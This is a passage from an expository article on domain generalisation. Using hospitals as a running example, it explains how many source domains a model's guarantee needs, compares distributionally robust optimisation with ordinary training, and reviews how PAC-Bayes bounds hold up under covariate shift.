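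Defenders of these methods reply that the benchmarks may not contain the shifts the methods were designed for. In the two-feature example, following B is better than following A at any new hospital where B agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. A benchmark of such hospitals would favour ordinary training, even if IRM had correctly identified A as the invariant feature. There is some evidence that the type of shift matters. Zhang and colleagues also altered their data to introduce realistic forms of confounding and sampling bias, and the specialised methods achieved significant gains in some of the confounded scenarios.

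A proposed repair of IRM also did well on shifts of this kind. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares it with ordinary training on two versions of Colored-MNIST. In one version, the ordinary model's loss was 0.13 in training and 0.73 in testing. The best variant of the new method had losses of 0.25 and 0.29, close to the ideal invariant predictor's test loss of 0.24. The usual form of IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing, the same as a model that gives each label a 50% chance for every image.

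These successes support the reply, but researchers had created the unstable relation in the data themselves. A hospital deciding whether to give up an accurate but possibly unstable feature needs to know how likely that feature is to fail there. If B agrees with the label 85% of the time at most hospitals and 10% at a few, following A instead loses 10 points of accuracy at most hospitals and gains 65 at the others. A is then more accurate on average across hospitals only if B fails at more than about 13% of them, and two training hospitals are far too few to estimate that share.

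## How many source domains are needed before a promise covers new ones?

Developers could estimate how often a feature fails if their hospitals were a random sample of all the places where the model might be used. Blanchard and colleagues proposed this view in 2011. In their setup, some domains from a population supply the training data, and the model then has to work on another domain from the same population. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) describes the task that motivated the idea, which was sorting blood cells automatically. Each patient is a domain, each cell is a case, and the label might be whether the cell is a lymphocyte, a type of white blood cell. A million labelled cells from one patient would show precisely what that patient's cells look like, but not how much cells differ between patients.

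### Counting hospitals

Suppose a finished model has an error rate below 10% at each of k hospitals, which the developers picked at random and did not use in training. If the model would fail this test at a share p of all hospitals, the chance of k passes in a row is (1 − p)^k. At 95% confidence, the developers can rule out every p that makes this chance less than 5%, so the failing share is at most

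1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Hospitals tested, all of which pass | Largest failing share at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the model fails at one hospital in the sample, the developers need 93 hospitals instead of 59 to keep the limit at 5%.

The number of patients doesn't appear in the formula. More patients at a hospital make it clearer whether the model passes there, but even with a million patients at each of five hospitals, the model could still fail at 45% of hospitals overall.

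Hospitals in a study are seldom a random sample, because those that share data tend to be large research centres with good electronic records. Suppose 20% of hospitals are research centres, and the model works at all of them and nowhere else. It would pass at any 59 research centres, and the formula would give a failing share of at most 5% when the true share is 80%. Shared equipment and software also reduce the effective sample size. If 59 hospitals belong to five chains and the model's success depends mostly on the chain, the effective sample size is closer to five than to 59.

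### When developers choose the model using the same hospitals

The calculation also requires developers to fix the model before they see the results from the k hospitals. Suppose they instead test 1,000 candidates and keep one that passes at all k. A candidate that fails at more than a share p of all hospitals has at most a (1 − p)^k chance of passing at all k, so the chance that at least one such candidate passes is at most 1,000(1 − p)^k. With 59 hospitals, the upper limit on the share of hospitals where the chosen model fails rises from 5% to about 15%, and reducing it to 5% takes 194 hospitals.

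A neural network class contains far too many models to count in this way. Dwork, Hu and Shao replace the count with a measure of how the class and the population of hospitals interact. They use the promise about most domains, which is that the risk is at most τ in all but a fraction γ of them. With τ = 30% and γ = 5%, for example, the model must be right about at least 70% of patients in at least 95% of hospitals. The theorem assumes that the class contains one model with a risk of at most τ − α at every hospital, where α is a safety margin. This model needn't be the best at any hospital. Unlike the invariance methods, the theorem assumes nothing else about how the hospitals are related.

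The new measure, the domain shattering dimension, is the largest number of domains for which every combination of passes and failures occurs for some model in the class. Here, a pass means a risk below τ − α, and a failure means a risk above τ. The definition resembles the VC dimension's, with hospitals in place of patients and passes and failures in place of labels.

Suppose there are three specialist hospitals, for hearts, lungs and kidneys, and the class can combine any heart rule with any lung rule and any kidney rule. All eight combinations of passing and failing are possible, so the dimension is at least 3, and success at two hospitals is no evidence of success at the third. Now suppose instead that every model's risks at two hospitals differ by at most α. No model can be below τ − α at one and above τ at the other, so the two can't belong to the same shattered set. If the population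 consists of five kinds of hospital, and any two hospitals of the same kind are this similar, the dimension is at most 5, however rich the class is.

The learner uses min-max training, which picks the model whose worst error rate across the source hospitals is lowest. If G is the domain shattering dimension, then with probability at least 1 − δ the failing share is at most a constant times

( G ln²k + ln(1/δ) ) / k

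The proof extends the argument about 1,000 candidates. Even an infinite class can produce only a limited number of patterns of passes and failures at a given set of hospitals, and this number replaces the 1,000. The theorem also requires enough patients at each hospital to estimate the error rate of every model in the class.

The assumption that one model is good everywhere is fairly harmless, because the proof uses it only to guarantee that some model passes at all the source hospitals. If min-max training finds such a model, developers can see that it passes, and the rest of the proof works without the assumption. The random draw is harder to replace, because the step from known to new hospitals relies on it.

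Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove that, in the worst case, no learner can do much better. When γ is small, it can't be less than about G/16k. With G = 100, a failing share of 5% therefore requires at least 125 hospitals. The upper bound would require more than 320,000 if its unstated constant were 1. Theorists call these bounds tight because they differ only by constants and logarithms, but a company can't use either number to decide how many hospitals to recruit.

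For a class of VC dimension d, the domain shattering dimension is at most of order d log(1/α), and some classes reach this limit. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, but they can shatter four hospitals when α is one percentage point and seven when α is a tenth of a point. To show this, Dwork, Hu and Shao arrange the labels so that changing the cut-off moves each hospital's error rate just above or just below 30%, in a different pattern at each hospital. Four hospitals have 16 possible combinations of passes and failures, and each of 16 cut-offs produces a different one.

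So if a class is learnable on a single domain, it is also learnable across a population of domains, given enough of them. But for the small MNIST network with a VC dimension of 4.4 million, the domain shattering dimension could be in the millions under this limit, far more than the number of hospitals in the world. A useful guarantee for such a network would have to come from similarities among the hospitals. Dwork, Hu and Shao acknowledge that the domain shattering dimension is generally hard to compute.

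### Why a low average promises less

Dwork, Hu and Shao compare two models to show how much weaker a promise about the average error is. The first errs on 30% of patients at every hospital. The second makes no errors at half of the hospitals and errs on 50% of patients at the rest, so its average error is 25%. Ordinary training on pooled data selects the second model, which exceeds a 30% limit at half of the hospitals, while min-max training selects the first, which never exceeds it.

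As in the earlier example of 20 hospitals, a low average limits how many can have high error rates, so the two goals are closer when errors are rare. Knowing how much error rates vary between hospitals also helps. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) uses a standard inequality which implies that at least 95% of hospitals have an error rate no more than 4.36 standard deviations above the average. If the average is 5% and the standard deviation is 3 points, the limit is 18%. But developers have to estimate the standard deviation from the hospitals they have. If five hospitals show a standard deviation of 3 points and error rates follow a normal distribution, the true value could be as high as 7.1 points at 95% confidence, which raises the limit to 36%.

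A bound on the average error across hospitals also gives a bound for every hospital if none of them is too unusual. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compare each domain with the average of all domains and require the density ratio between them to have a second moment of at most C. Under covariate shift, this implies that a model with average error r has an error of at most r + √((C − 1) r (1 − r)) at any hospital. With r = 5%, the bound is 12% if C is 1.1 and 27% if C is 2. However, as the example of the 100 measurements showed, C can be enormous even when no single measurement differs much.

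### Hospitals that nobody drew at random

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu want to use data from well-funded hospitals to build models for rural populations that supply no data. They drop the assumption that domains are drawn at random, and their guarantee has to hold even if an adversary picks both the source hospitals and the target.

No learner can guarantee a fixed error rate on these terms, because the sources might all be identical and the target might be nothing like them. Their guarantee, which the two-feature example illustrated earlier, is therefore competitive, meaning that it compares the learner with other models. If ĥ is the learner's model and the surviving models are those with an error rate of at most b at every source, then

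R_T(ĥ) ≤ max over the surviving models f of R_T(f) + ε

The comparison is with the worst survivor because even knowing the source distributions exactly would give no reason to prefer one survivor to another. The guarantee is strong if every survivor does well on the target, which may happen when the sources are varied enough. If the sources are all alike, some survivors may be wrong about every target patient, which would make the guarantee empty. Developers can't tell from source data alone which case they are in.

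Any surviving model meets the guarantee, so the learner only has to find one from a limited number of patients. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu assume that some model in the class has an error rate of at most a at every source, where a is less than b. With k sources and a class of VC dimension d, the total number of labelled source patients needed in the worst case is, up to constants and logarithms,

b/(b − a)² × k × ( d + ln(1/δ) )

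If a = 10%, b = 20%, d = 100 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,060 patients per hospital, or 412,000 for 200 hospitals.

The factor k comes from models that fail at only one hospital. In the hardest case, one model is good everywhere and each of the others fails at exactly one source hospital. Data from one hospital can't show that a model fails at another, so the learner needs a full sample from each. It also has to choose the good model, because that model is always right on the target while each of the others is wrong half the time.

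The requirement would be much lower, on the order of k + d patients, if the model only had to do well at the known hospitals. A learner could then combine models. For example, if three models each fail at a different hospital, a majority vote can be accurate at all the known hospitals, since at least two of the three are good at each one. But on the target in the hardest case, the vote would be wrong half the time, like the models it combines.

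The factor k also disappears if the surviving models may fail at a small share γ of the sources, because the learner then has to reject only models that fail at more than that share. With γ = 5%, a hospital picked at random has more than a 5% chance of exposing such a model, so the learner can sample hospitals instead of checking them all. In the formula, 1/γ replaces k. The total falls to about 41,200 patients, whether there are 200 hospitals or 2,000. The reduction is much smaller with 20 hospitals, since 5% of them is a single hospital.

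This relaxation weakens the guarantee, because the worst surviving model now comes from a larger set. If only one of the 200 sources is rural, a model that fails there can survive, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the learner's model failing at a rural target too. The relaxed version is reasonable if the sources where a model fails are likely to be anomalies, but not if they are the ones that most resemble the target.

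Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also apply this result to hospitals drawn at random. When the parameters other than d are fixed, the total number of patients no longer has to grow with the number of hospitals. But the number of hospitals must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the limit on the share of new hospitals where the model fails rises by γ.

In the worst case, labelled patients from the target reduce the need for source data by at most a constant factor until their number reaches the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², which is enough to learn from the target alone. With d = 100 and ε = 5%, this is about 41,000 patients, ignoring constants. It falls to about 2,100 if some surviving model makes no errors on the target. In the hardest cases, each target label provides only slight evidence about which of many models is right, so a small sample can't replace much of the source data.

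Easier problems can need far fewer target labels. One labelled target patient was enough in the earlier example where the learner had to choose between "everyone is sick" and "everyone is healthy". Testing one finished model at the target also takes far fewer labels than training one there.

### Can any method do much better than ordinary training?

Many domain-generalisation methods aim for a lower average error at new hospitals than ordinary training achieves. Li and colleagues bound this average for every model in a class. With k hospitals drawn at random and m patients from each, it is at most the average training error plus

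2𝓡(km) + 2𝓡(k) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2km ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2k )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on a sample of the given size. The terms with km shrink as the total number of patients grows, while those with k shrink only as developers add hospitals. With five hospitals, 10,000 patients from each and 95% confidence, the last term is 199 percentage points and the one before it is 2 points. The last term falls below 100 points at 20 hospitals and below 10 points at about 2,000.

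Developers who can collect data from only 10,000 patients, and who care only about average performance, should therefore spread those patients over as many hospitals as possible. One patient from each of 10,000 random hospitals is an ordinary random sample from the pooled population, so Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points applies to a finished model. To promise something about most hospitals, developers need enough patients at each one to tell whether the model passes there. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, argues that each domain needs some minimum number of cases however many domains there are. But this argument rearranges an upper bound, which can show that a number of cases is enough but not that it is necessary.

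Li and colleagues also show that ordinary training comes close to the lowest average risk in the class. For typical classes, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√k + 1/√(km). They argue that researchers who claim a method does better should either prove a faster rate or show that its models can extrapolate to new domains, which would probably require assumptions about how the data arise. A later version of their paper, *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, adds lower bounds for all methods and concludes that none can significantly outperform ordinary training in the settings it considers.

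*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of hospitals needed, even with unlimited patients from each. In the paper's construction, each hospital has its own label for each kind of patient, which agrees with a general rule only slightly more often than not. Unlimited data would reveal all of a hospital's labels, but each label would still be only weak evidence of the general rule for that kind of patient. To come within ε of the best possible average error, a learner therefore needs on the order of d/ε² hospitals in the worst case. By comparison, the datasets in DomainBed have between three and six domains each, and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, has five.

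They also trained nine methods on Colored-MNIST with different numbers of training domains, each with a randomly chosen relation between colour and label. The table gives the test accuracy of two of the methods.

| Training domains | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

No model could be expected to beat 75% accuracy, because a quarter of the labels are wrong at random and colour has no relation to the label in the test domain. That choice of test domain favours ordinary training. Across many random domains, the relation between colour and label averages out to zero, so a model trained on the pooled data learns to ignore colour. The experiment shows that more domains help when the test domain is in the middle of the population, but it doesn't test one at the edge.

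Other theorists reach similar conclusions about ordinary training, which minimises the average source error. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* reports that, under some conditions, this is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and offers this as an explanation for the DomainBed results. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* considers an adversary that creates new test distributions by reweighting subgroups. Against this adversary, ordinary training, in some cases with added noise, is minimax-optimal, meaning no method has a better worst case.

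These results are consistent with the example in which ordinary training chose a model that failed at half of the hospitals, because that model had the lower average error. They also describe the hardest problems in each setting, so a specialised method can still do better on a problem that fits its assumptions. In the earlier two-feature example, invariance helped because feature B was far less reliable at the new hospital than at either training hospital. If developers had used a large random sample of hospitals, they would probably have seen some where B failed.

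A smaller shift gap doesn't show that a method is better. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that specialised methods had a smaller gap than ordinary training on most problems, but that ordinary training was more accurate on new domains. A method with an error rate of 10% at the source and 14% at the target has a smaller gap than one with 5% and 12% (4 points rather than 7), but a hospital in the target domain would be better off with the second method because it makes fewer errors there.

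Li and colleagues suggest keeping ordinary training but changing how developers choose its settings, such as the strength of the penalty on complex models. Developers usually compare settings on held-out patients from the training hospitals, which overestimates performance at new hospitals. Leaving out one whole hospital at a time avoids this bias if the hospitals are a random sample. In their experiments with linear models on DomainBed, leaving out whole domains led to better choices, and the best settings for new domains penalised complexity more heavily than the best settings for familiar ones. With five hospitals, the estimate averages only five error rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average has a standard error of about 2.7 points, however many patients each hospital provides.

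## What do worst-case guarantees over a set of shifts promise?

Five hospitals reveal little about hospitals in general, especially if nobody drew them at random. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does without a population of domains. Developers choose a set 𝒬 of possible target domains around the source, then look for the model whose highest risk in that set is as low as possible:

minimise over h in H: max over Q in 𝒬 of R_Q(h)

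Let B be the highest risk of the trained model h over the distributions in the set 𝒬. If the target T is in 𝒬, then R_T(h) ≤ B by definition. This bound needs no separate assumption of covariate shift, invariance or small joint error, because any such assumption is part of the choice of 𝒬. Developers estimate B from a sample, so they also need an allowance for sampling error.

### Any tenth of the patients

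Suppose a model errs on 5% of source patients, and the target may be any subpopulation that makes up at least 10% of the source. Among 10,000 source patients the model makes 500 errors. The smallest allowed subpopulation has 1,000 patients and could include all 500 errors, so the error rate in the target can reach 50%.

Limiting the density ratio to 10 gives the same set. This ratio compares the probabilities of each case's input and label together, whereas reweighting under covariate shift compares only inputs. Restricting the source to a tenth of its patients makes each remaining case 10 times as likely, and a larger subpopulation has a smaller ratio. Conversely, if no case is more than 10 times as likely in the target as in the source, then p_S − p_T/10 is never negative. The source is therefore a mixture of one-tenth target and nine-tenths some other distribution, so the target is a tenth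 of the source.

| Smallest subpopulation, as a share of the source | Limit on the density ratio | Highest error of a model with 5% source error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 20% | 5 | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% |
| 5% | 20 | 100% |

The highest error is the source error times the limit, up to 100%. The model with the lowest source error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, so for error counts this kind of DRO selects the same model as ordinary training. The two methods can select different models if the loss is graded, for example if it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. DRO then minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst-predicted tenth of cases.

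The promise can be much stronger under covariate shift, where only the inputs may change. If the model has the same 5% chance of error on every chart, its error rate is 5% in every target, because changing the mix of charts cannot raise the average. If it instead always errs on certain charts and never on the rest, the limit is still 50%. Developers have to estimate how the chance of error varies between charts to tell these cases apart.

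### Other ways to draw the set

*DRO* (2025) introduces a software library for this kind of training and lists 14 formulations. Many of them measure how far a domain is from the source and include every domain within a chosen radius.

An f-divergence ball limits the average of a function of the density ratio w instead of the maximum of w. It contains every domain for which E_S[f(w)] is at most the radius, where f is convex with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = w ln w gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the χ² divergence, which equals E_S[w²] − 1.

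Such a ball can soon become too large to be useful. If a model errs on 5% of source patients, those patients form a distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source is ln 20, or about 3.0. Any ball with at least that radius includes a domain where the model is always wrong. The divergence in the earlier example of 100 shifted measurements was 12.5, so the model's worst-case error over any ball that includes that target is 100%.

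Sets based on these ratios also exclude any target with inputs that never occur in the source. A contamination set allows them. It contains every mixture of 1 − ε parts source and ε parts anything at all, and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives its worst-case risk as

(1 − ε) × source risk + ε × highest possible loss

In the pneumonia example, children make up 30% of the target, so an error rate of 5% on adults gives a limit of 33.5%. No learner could guarantee an error rate below 15% in this case. Caprio and colleagues extend the idea to several source domains by contaminating each one and including all mixtures of the results. The worst-case risk is then the highest of the separate limits. Their guarantee still assumes that the new domain belongs to the set.

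A Wasserstein ball contains every domain reachable by moving the source cases a limited average distance. These domains can include inputs absent from the source, but the worst case can be unrealistic. Suppose temperatures are spread evenly from 36 to 40 degrees, and a model that flags everyone above 38 makes no errors. If a new thermometer reads 0.02 degrees too high for everyone, the model errs on 0.5% of patients. The ball with a radius of 0.02 also includes a thermometer that is wrong only for patients near 38, moving each of their readings just across the cut-off. The average movement is still 0.02 degrees, but the model errs on 14% of patients.

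### Mixtures of known groups

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn that using divergence balls can lead to training a model for implausible distributions. They use group DRO, in which developers divide the training data into groups and the set contains every mixture of those groups. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the risk of the worst group. Group DRO is therefore min-max training with groups in place of hospitals.

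If the groups are the sick and the healthy, group DRO covers every label shift. The earlier model that misses 20% of sick patients and flags 5% of healthy ones has a worst-case error of 20%, when everyone is sick. If developers allow only mixtures with at most 10% sick patients, its worst-case error falls to 6.5%.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on classifying hair as blond or dark in photographs of celebrities. They formed four groups from hair colour and gender, of which blond men were the smallest, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. An ordinary network classified 94.8% of test images correctly, but only 41.1% in its worst group. A network trained with group DRO also scored 41.1% in its worst group. Both networks fitted nearly every training image, so training on the worst-case objective could improve nothing further.

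The results changed when a much heavier penalty on large weights stopped the networks from fitting all the training data. Accuracy in the worst group was then 86.7% with group DRO, compared with 37.8% with ordinary training. Overall accuracy was lower with group DRO, at 93.5% compared with 95.8%.

The guarantee is also imprecise for small groups. In a similar test with photographs of birds, the smallest training group had 56 images. Even with the heavy penalty, accuracy in that group fell by 15.4 points from training to testing, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. With only 56 held-out cases from a group, Hoeffding's margin for its error rate would be 18 points.

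Often nobody has recorded the relevant groups. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) estimate them by clustering the internal representations of TabPFN, a model pretrained for tabular data. They then retrain a tiny part of the model with group DRO. In their own tests on five datasets, average accuracy in the worst true group rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. The gains were smaller when they trained on census data from one US state and tested on another. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.3% on average over three pairs of states, but fell from 71.9% to 66.4% when they trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan.

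Using estimated groups can improve a model, but a guarantee over those groups may not hold for the true ones. Suppose a model has an error rate of 60% on a group that makes up 5% of patients, and 5% on everyone else. If the clustering spreads this group evenly over all the clusters, every cluster has an error rate of about 8%. The group DRO guarantee would then be about 8%, but the error rate at a clinic that treats only this group would be 60%.

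### How large should the set be?

Enlarging the set can't lower a given model's worst-case risk, so a larger, safer set gives a weaker guarantee. Training against a larger set can also produce a worse model. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between a robust model's loss on the target and the lowest achievable loss on it. Two terms in the bound depend on the radius of the Wasserstein ball. One is the distance from the target to the nearest domain in the ball, multiplied by the most that any model's loss can change per unit of distance. The other is how much the best source model's loss can rise inside the ball.

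For example, suppose the target is 3 units from the source, the most sensitive model's loss can rise by 10 points per unit, and the best source model is half as sensitive.

| Radius | Shift outside the ball | Cost of robustness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 30 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| 1 | 20 points | 5 points | 25 points |
| 3 | 0 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| 6 | 0 points | 30 points | 30 points |

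The best radius equals the distance to the target. If the best source model were as sensitive as any other, the sum would be 30 points for every radius up to 3 and higher for larger radii. This bound would then give no reason to prefer DRO to ordinary training.

The source data are the same whether the target is 1 unit away or 10, so they can't determine the right radius. Statistical theory offers formulas for a radius, but these usually account for the difference between the sample and the source rather than the shift to the target. Li, Mao and colleagues point out that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. With unlimited data, such a ball would contain only the source itself. Developers with data from several hospitals could use the largest distance between any two of them as the radius, but they would be assuming that the next hospital differs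 no more than these do.

Robust satisficing avoids having to choose a radius. Developers choose an acceptable loss τ, and training looks for the model with the smallest k such that, for every domain Q,

R_Q(h) ≤ τ + k × (distance of Q from the source sample)

With τ = 8% and k = 4 points per unit, the limit is 12% for a target 1 unit away and 20% for one 3 units away. A hospital still has to know its distance to calculate its limit. Li, Mao and colleagues find that DRO has the advantage when developers know the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can give a tighter bound when they know the direction but greatly underestimate the size.

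### What changes in real data?

The type of shift a set allows matters as much as the set's size. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied US census records and traffic data. They trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and divided the loss of accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in how outcomes depend on the inputs (concept shift). To separate the two, they compared the places or periods on the kinds of input found in both.

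| Task | Source and target | Accuracy lost | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Long taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
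| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

Liu and colleagues report on 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of these pairs, and for more than 60% of the loss in 70% of the pairs. The results are limited to pairs with large losses in one kind of data, and Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

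The model's error rate was 18.3% in California and 28.6% in Puerto Rico, and about 9 of the 10.3 points between them come from concept shift. A set that allows only the inputs to change rules out concept shift, so it would not include Puerto Rico, however large developers made it. A set that limits the density ratio of whole cases can include concept shift, but the guarantee is weak. If no kind of case were more than twice as likely in Puerto Rico as in California, the error bound would be 36.6%. If even one kind were six times as likely, the set would need a limit of at least 6, and the bound would be vacuous because it would exceed 100%.

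Better data can turn concept shift into covariate shift. Liu and colleagues suspected that the income model failed in Puerto Rico partly because the data didn't record how well people spoke English. When they added this feature, the accuracy loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so developers need to know something about the target to choose which features to record.

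DRO did not reliably help with these shifts. In the 2023 comparison of 22 methods, its ranking varied widely between pairs and its accuracy depended heavily on its settings. It improved markedly when the researchers chose those settings using labelled target data, which is consistent with source data not being enough to determine the set of shifts. DRO was at some disadvantage in the comparison because it used simple neural networks, while several competitors used ensembles of decision trees, which tend to do better on tables. An August 2025 revision of the study, covering 45 methods and 172 pairs, reports that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the choice of set or radius.

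### A promise that others can dispute

Kapteyn, Willcox and Philpott, who apply DRO to engineering design, explain that it requires the designer to select a set of possible distributions. This is a burden, but it also makes the designer state the assumption openly. Suppose a company promises an error rate of at most 20% wherever no kind of patient is more than four times as common as in its training data. If newborns are 1% of the training data and 12% of a hospital's patients, the hospital can see from its admission records, without diagnoses or access to the model, that the promise doesn't cover it. The hospital can't check the joint error in the divergence bounds this way.

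Admission records can show that a hospital is outside the set, but they can't confirm that it is inside. A rare combination of age, illness and treatment might be 10 times as common there without anyone noticing, and the records don't show whether the same chart implies the same diagnosis there.

A set of shifts is also easier to dispute when developers describe it in terms others understand. Doctors can read a list of patient groups and notice that it leaves out people on dialysis, but they can't judge whether their hospital lies within a Wasserstein distance of 0.3 in a neural network's feature space.

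## How do the bounds fare when someone computes them?

Researchers who prove a bound seldom compute it. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 domain adaptation bounds from papers published between 2007 and 2021 and found that none of the papers had computed the whole bound. Some had computed one or more of the terms, generally for models simpler than neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore computed the bounds for neural networks themselves, under conditions that favoured the bounds. Vedantam and colleagues trained about 12,000 networks and checked whether the bounds predicted which ones would do well in a new domain.

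### How PAC-Bayes bounds work

Under covariate shift and overlap, three of the 25 bounds need no target labels, but the way two of them limit sampling error is intractable for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson replaced that part of each with a PAC-Bayes bound, which the third already used. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

A PAC-Bayes bound doesn't apply to a single network. It limits the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution ρ, called the posterior. To draw one, developers usually take the trained network and add a little random noise to each weight. They also need a second distribution π, called the prior, which they must choose without looking at the data used to compute the bound. With m cases from one domain, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

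average R(h) ≤ (1/γ) × average R̂(h) + ( D + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)m )

Both averages are over networks h drawn from ρ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that developers fix in advance. The theorem holds for every posterior at once, so developers can use all their data to train the network. But the last term, the complexity term, grows as training moves the network away from the prior. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can have a small complexity term if training barely changes it.

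If the prior and posterior both use normal noise with standard deviation σ, D is the squared distance between their central weights divided by 2σ². For one network in the study, which had about 977,000 weights, σ = 0.03 gives a D of about 5,000 if the two centres differ by 0.003 in each weight, and about 50 if they differ by 0.0003. More noise would reduce D but would also make the randomly drawn networks less accurate.

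### The effect of a density ratio of 11

To allow for covariate shift, Breitholtz and Johansson multiply each source error by its density ratio, as in ordinary reweighting. The PAC-Bayes theorem requires losses of at most 1, but a weighted error can be as large as the maximum weight M. They therefore divide all the losses by M, apply the theorem and multiply the result by M:

average R_T(h) ≤ (1/γ) × average R̂_w(h) + M × ( D + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)m )

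The table gives the complexity term for 100,000 cases, γ = 0.5 and 95% confidence.

| Divergence D | No shift (M = 1) | Maximum weight of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

With D = 5,000 and no shift, the complexity term adds 10 percentage points, so the bound can still be useful. Under a shift with a maximum weight of 11, the term rises to 110 points for the same network, and the bound is vacuous even if the network makes no errors. The shift multiplies this allowance for sampling error whether or not it makes the network less accurate.

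Setting γ to 0.5 also doubles the weighted error. If that error is 5% and D is 50, the bound is 11.2%, compared with 8.1% at γ = 0.8. Breitholtz and Johansson tried seven values of γ for this bound, none between 0.5 and 0.99, and adjusted δ for the number of attempts. They mention a finer search as one way to tighten their results.

### Using part of the data to set the prior

A prior that uses no data might be centred on the network's random starting weights. Training soon moves the weights far from there, so D becomes very large. Breitholtz and Johansson avoid this with a data-dependent prior, a method that earlier researchers had developed for data without a shift:

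1. Set aside a random share α of the source data, such as 30%.
2. Train the network on that share for one epoch (one pass through the data), and centre the prior on the resulting weights.
3. Continue training on all the source data for up to five epochs, and centre the posterior on the new weights.
4. Compute the bound using only the source data outside the share α.

The bound is still valid because the prior doesn't depend on the cases used in step 4, and D accounts for the posterior's dependence on them.

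If developers skip step 3 and use the same distribution for the prior and the posterior, D is 0 and the complexity term in the example above falls to less than a tenth of a percentage point. The bound is then little more than a weighted test on held-out data. So data-dependent priors can give tight bounds partly because they make the calculation more like an ordinary test.

There is a limit to how much data the prior should use. When Breitholtz and Johansson gave it a very large share, the bounds loosened again because too few cases remained for step 4.

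### Digits and chest X-rays

Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by design. In the first, networks had to decide whether a digit was below 5. The images were a mix of MNIST digits and MNIST-M digits, which have photographic backgrounds. The source includes 11/12 of the MNIST zeros and 1/12 of the MNIST-M zeros. The fraction of MNIST-M images in the source rises by 1/12 with each digit, and the target contains all the remaining images. An MNIST-M zero is therefore about 11 times as likely in the target as in the source.

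The second task uses two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. The source contains CheXpert and a random 20% of ChestX-ray14, and the target is the other 80%, or 89,696 images. The networks had to recognise X-rays labelled "No Finding". The maximum density ratio is again about 11.

Breitholtz and Johansson treated the weights as exact because they had mixed the data themselves. This makes the X-ray task much easier than the problem a hospital would face. CheXpert images cannot occur in the target, so they all have a weight of 0. The weighted error therefore depends only on the roughly 22,400 ChestX-ray14 images in the source. These come from the same distribution as the target, so calculating the weighted error is equivalent to testing the networks on that many labelled target images. Developers who had that many and kept them out of training could use Hoeffding's inequality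 instead, with a margin of 0.9 percentage points.

Developers would have to estimate the weights, which *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) calls a core difficulty. Suppose a network errs on 10% of the CheXpert images and 25% of the ChestX-ray14 images, which are the target, so its target risk is 25%. If developers estimate a weight of 8 for ChestX-ray14 instead of 11, and 0.3 for CheXpert instead of 0, the weighted error is only about 21%. A tight bound based on these estimates could fall below the true risk, though a loose one might still exceed it.

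### The four bounds

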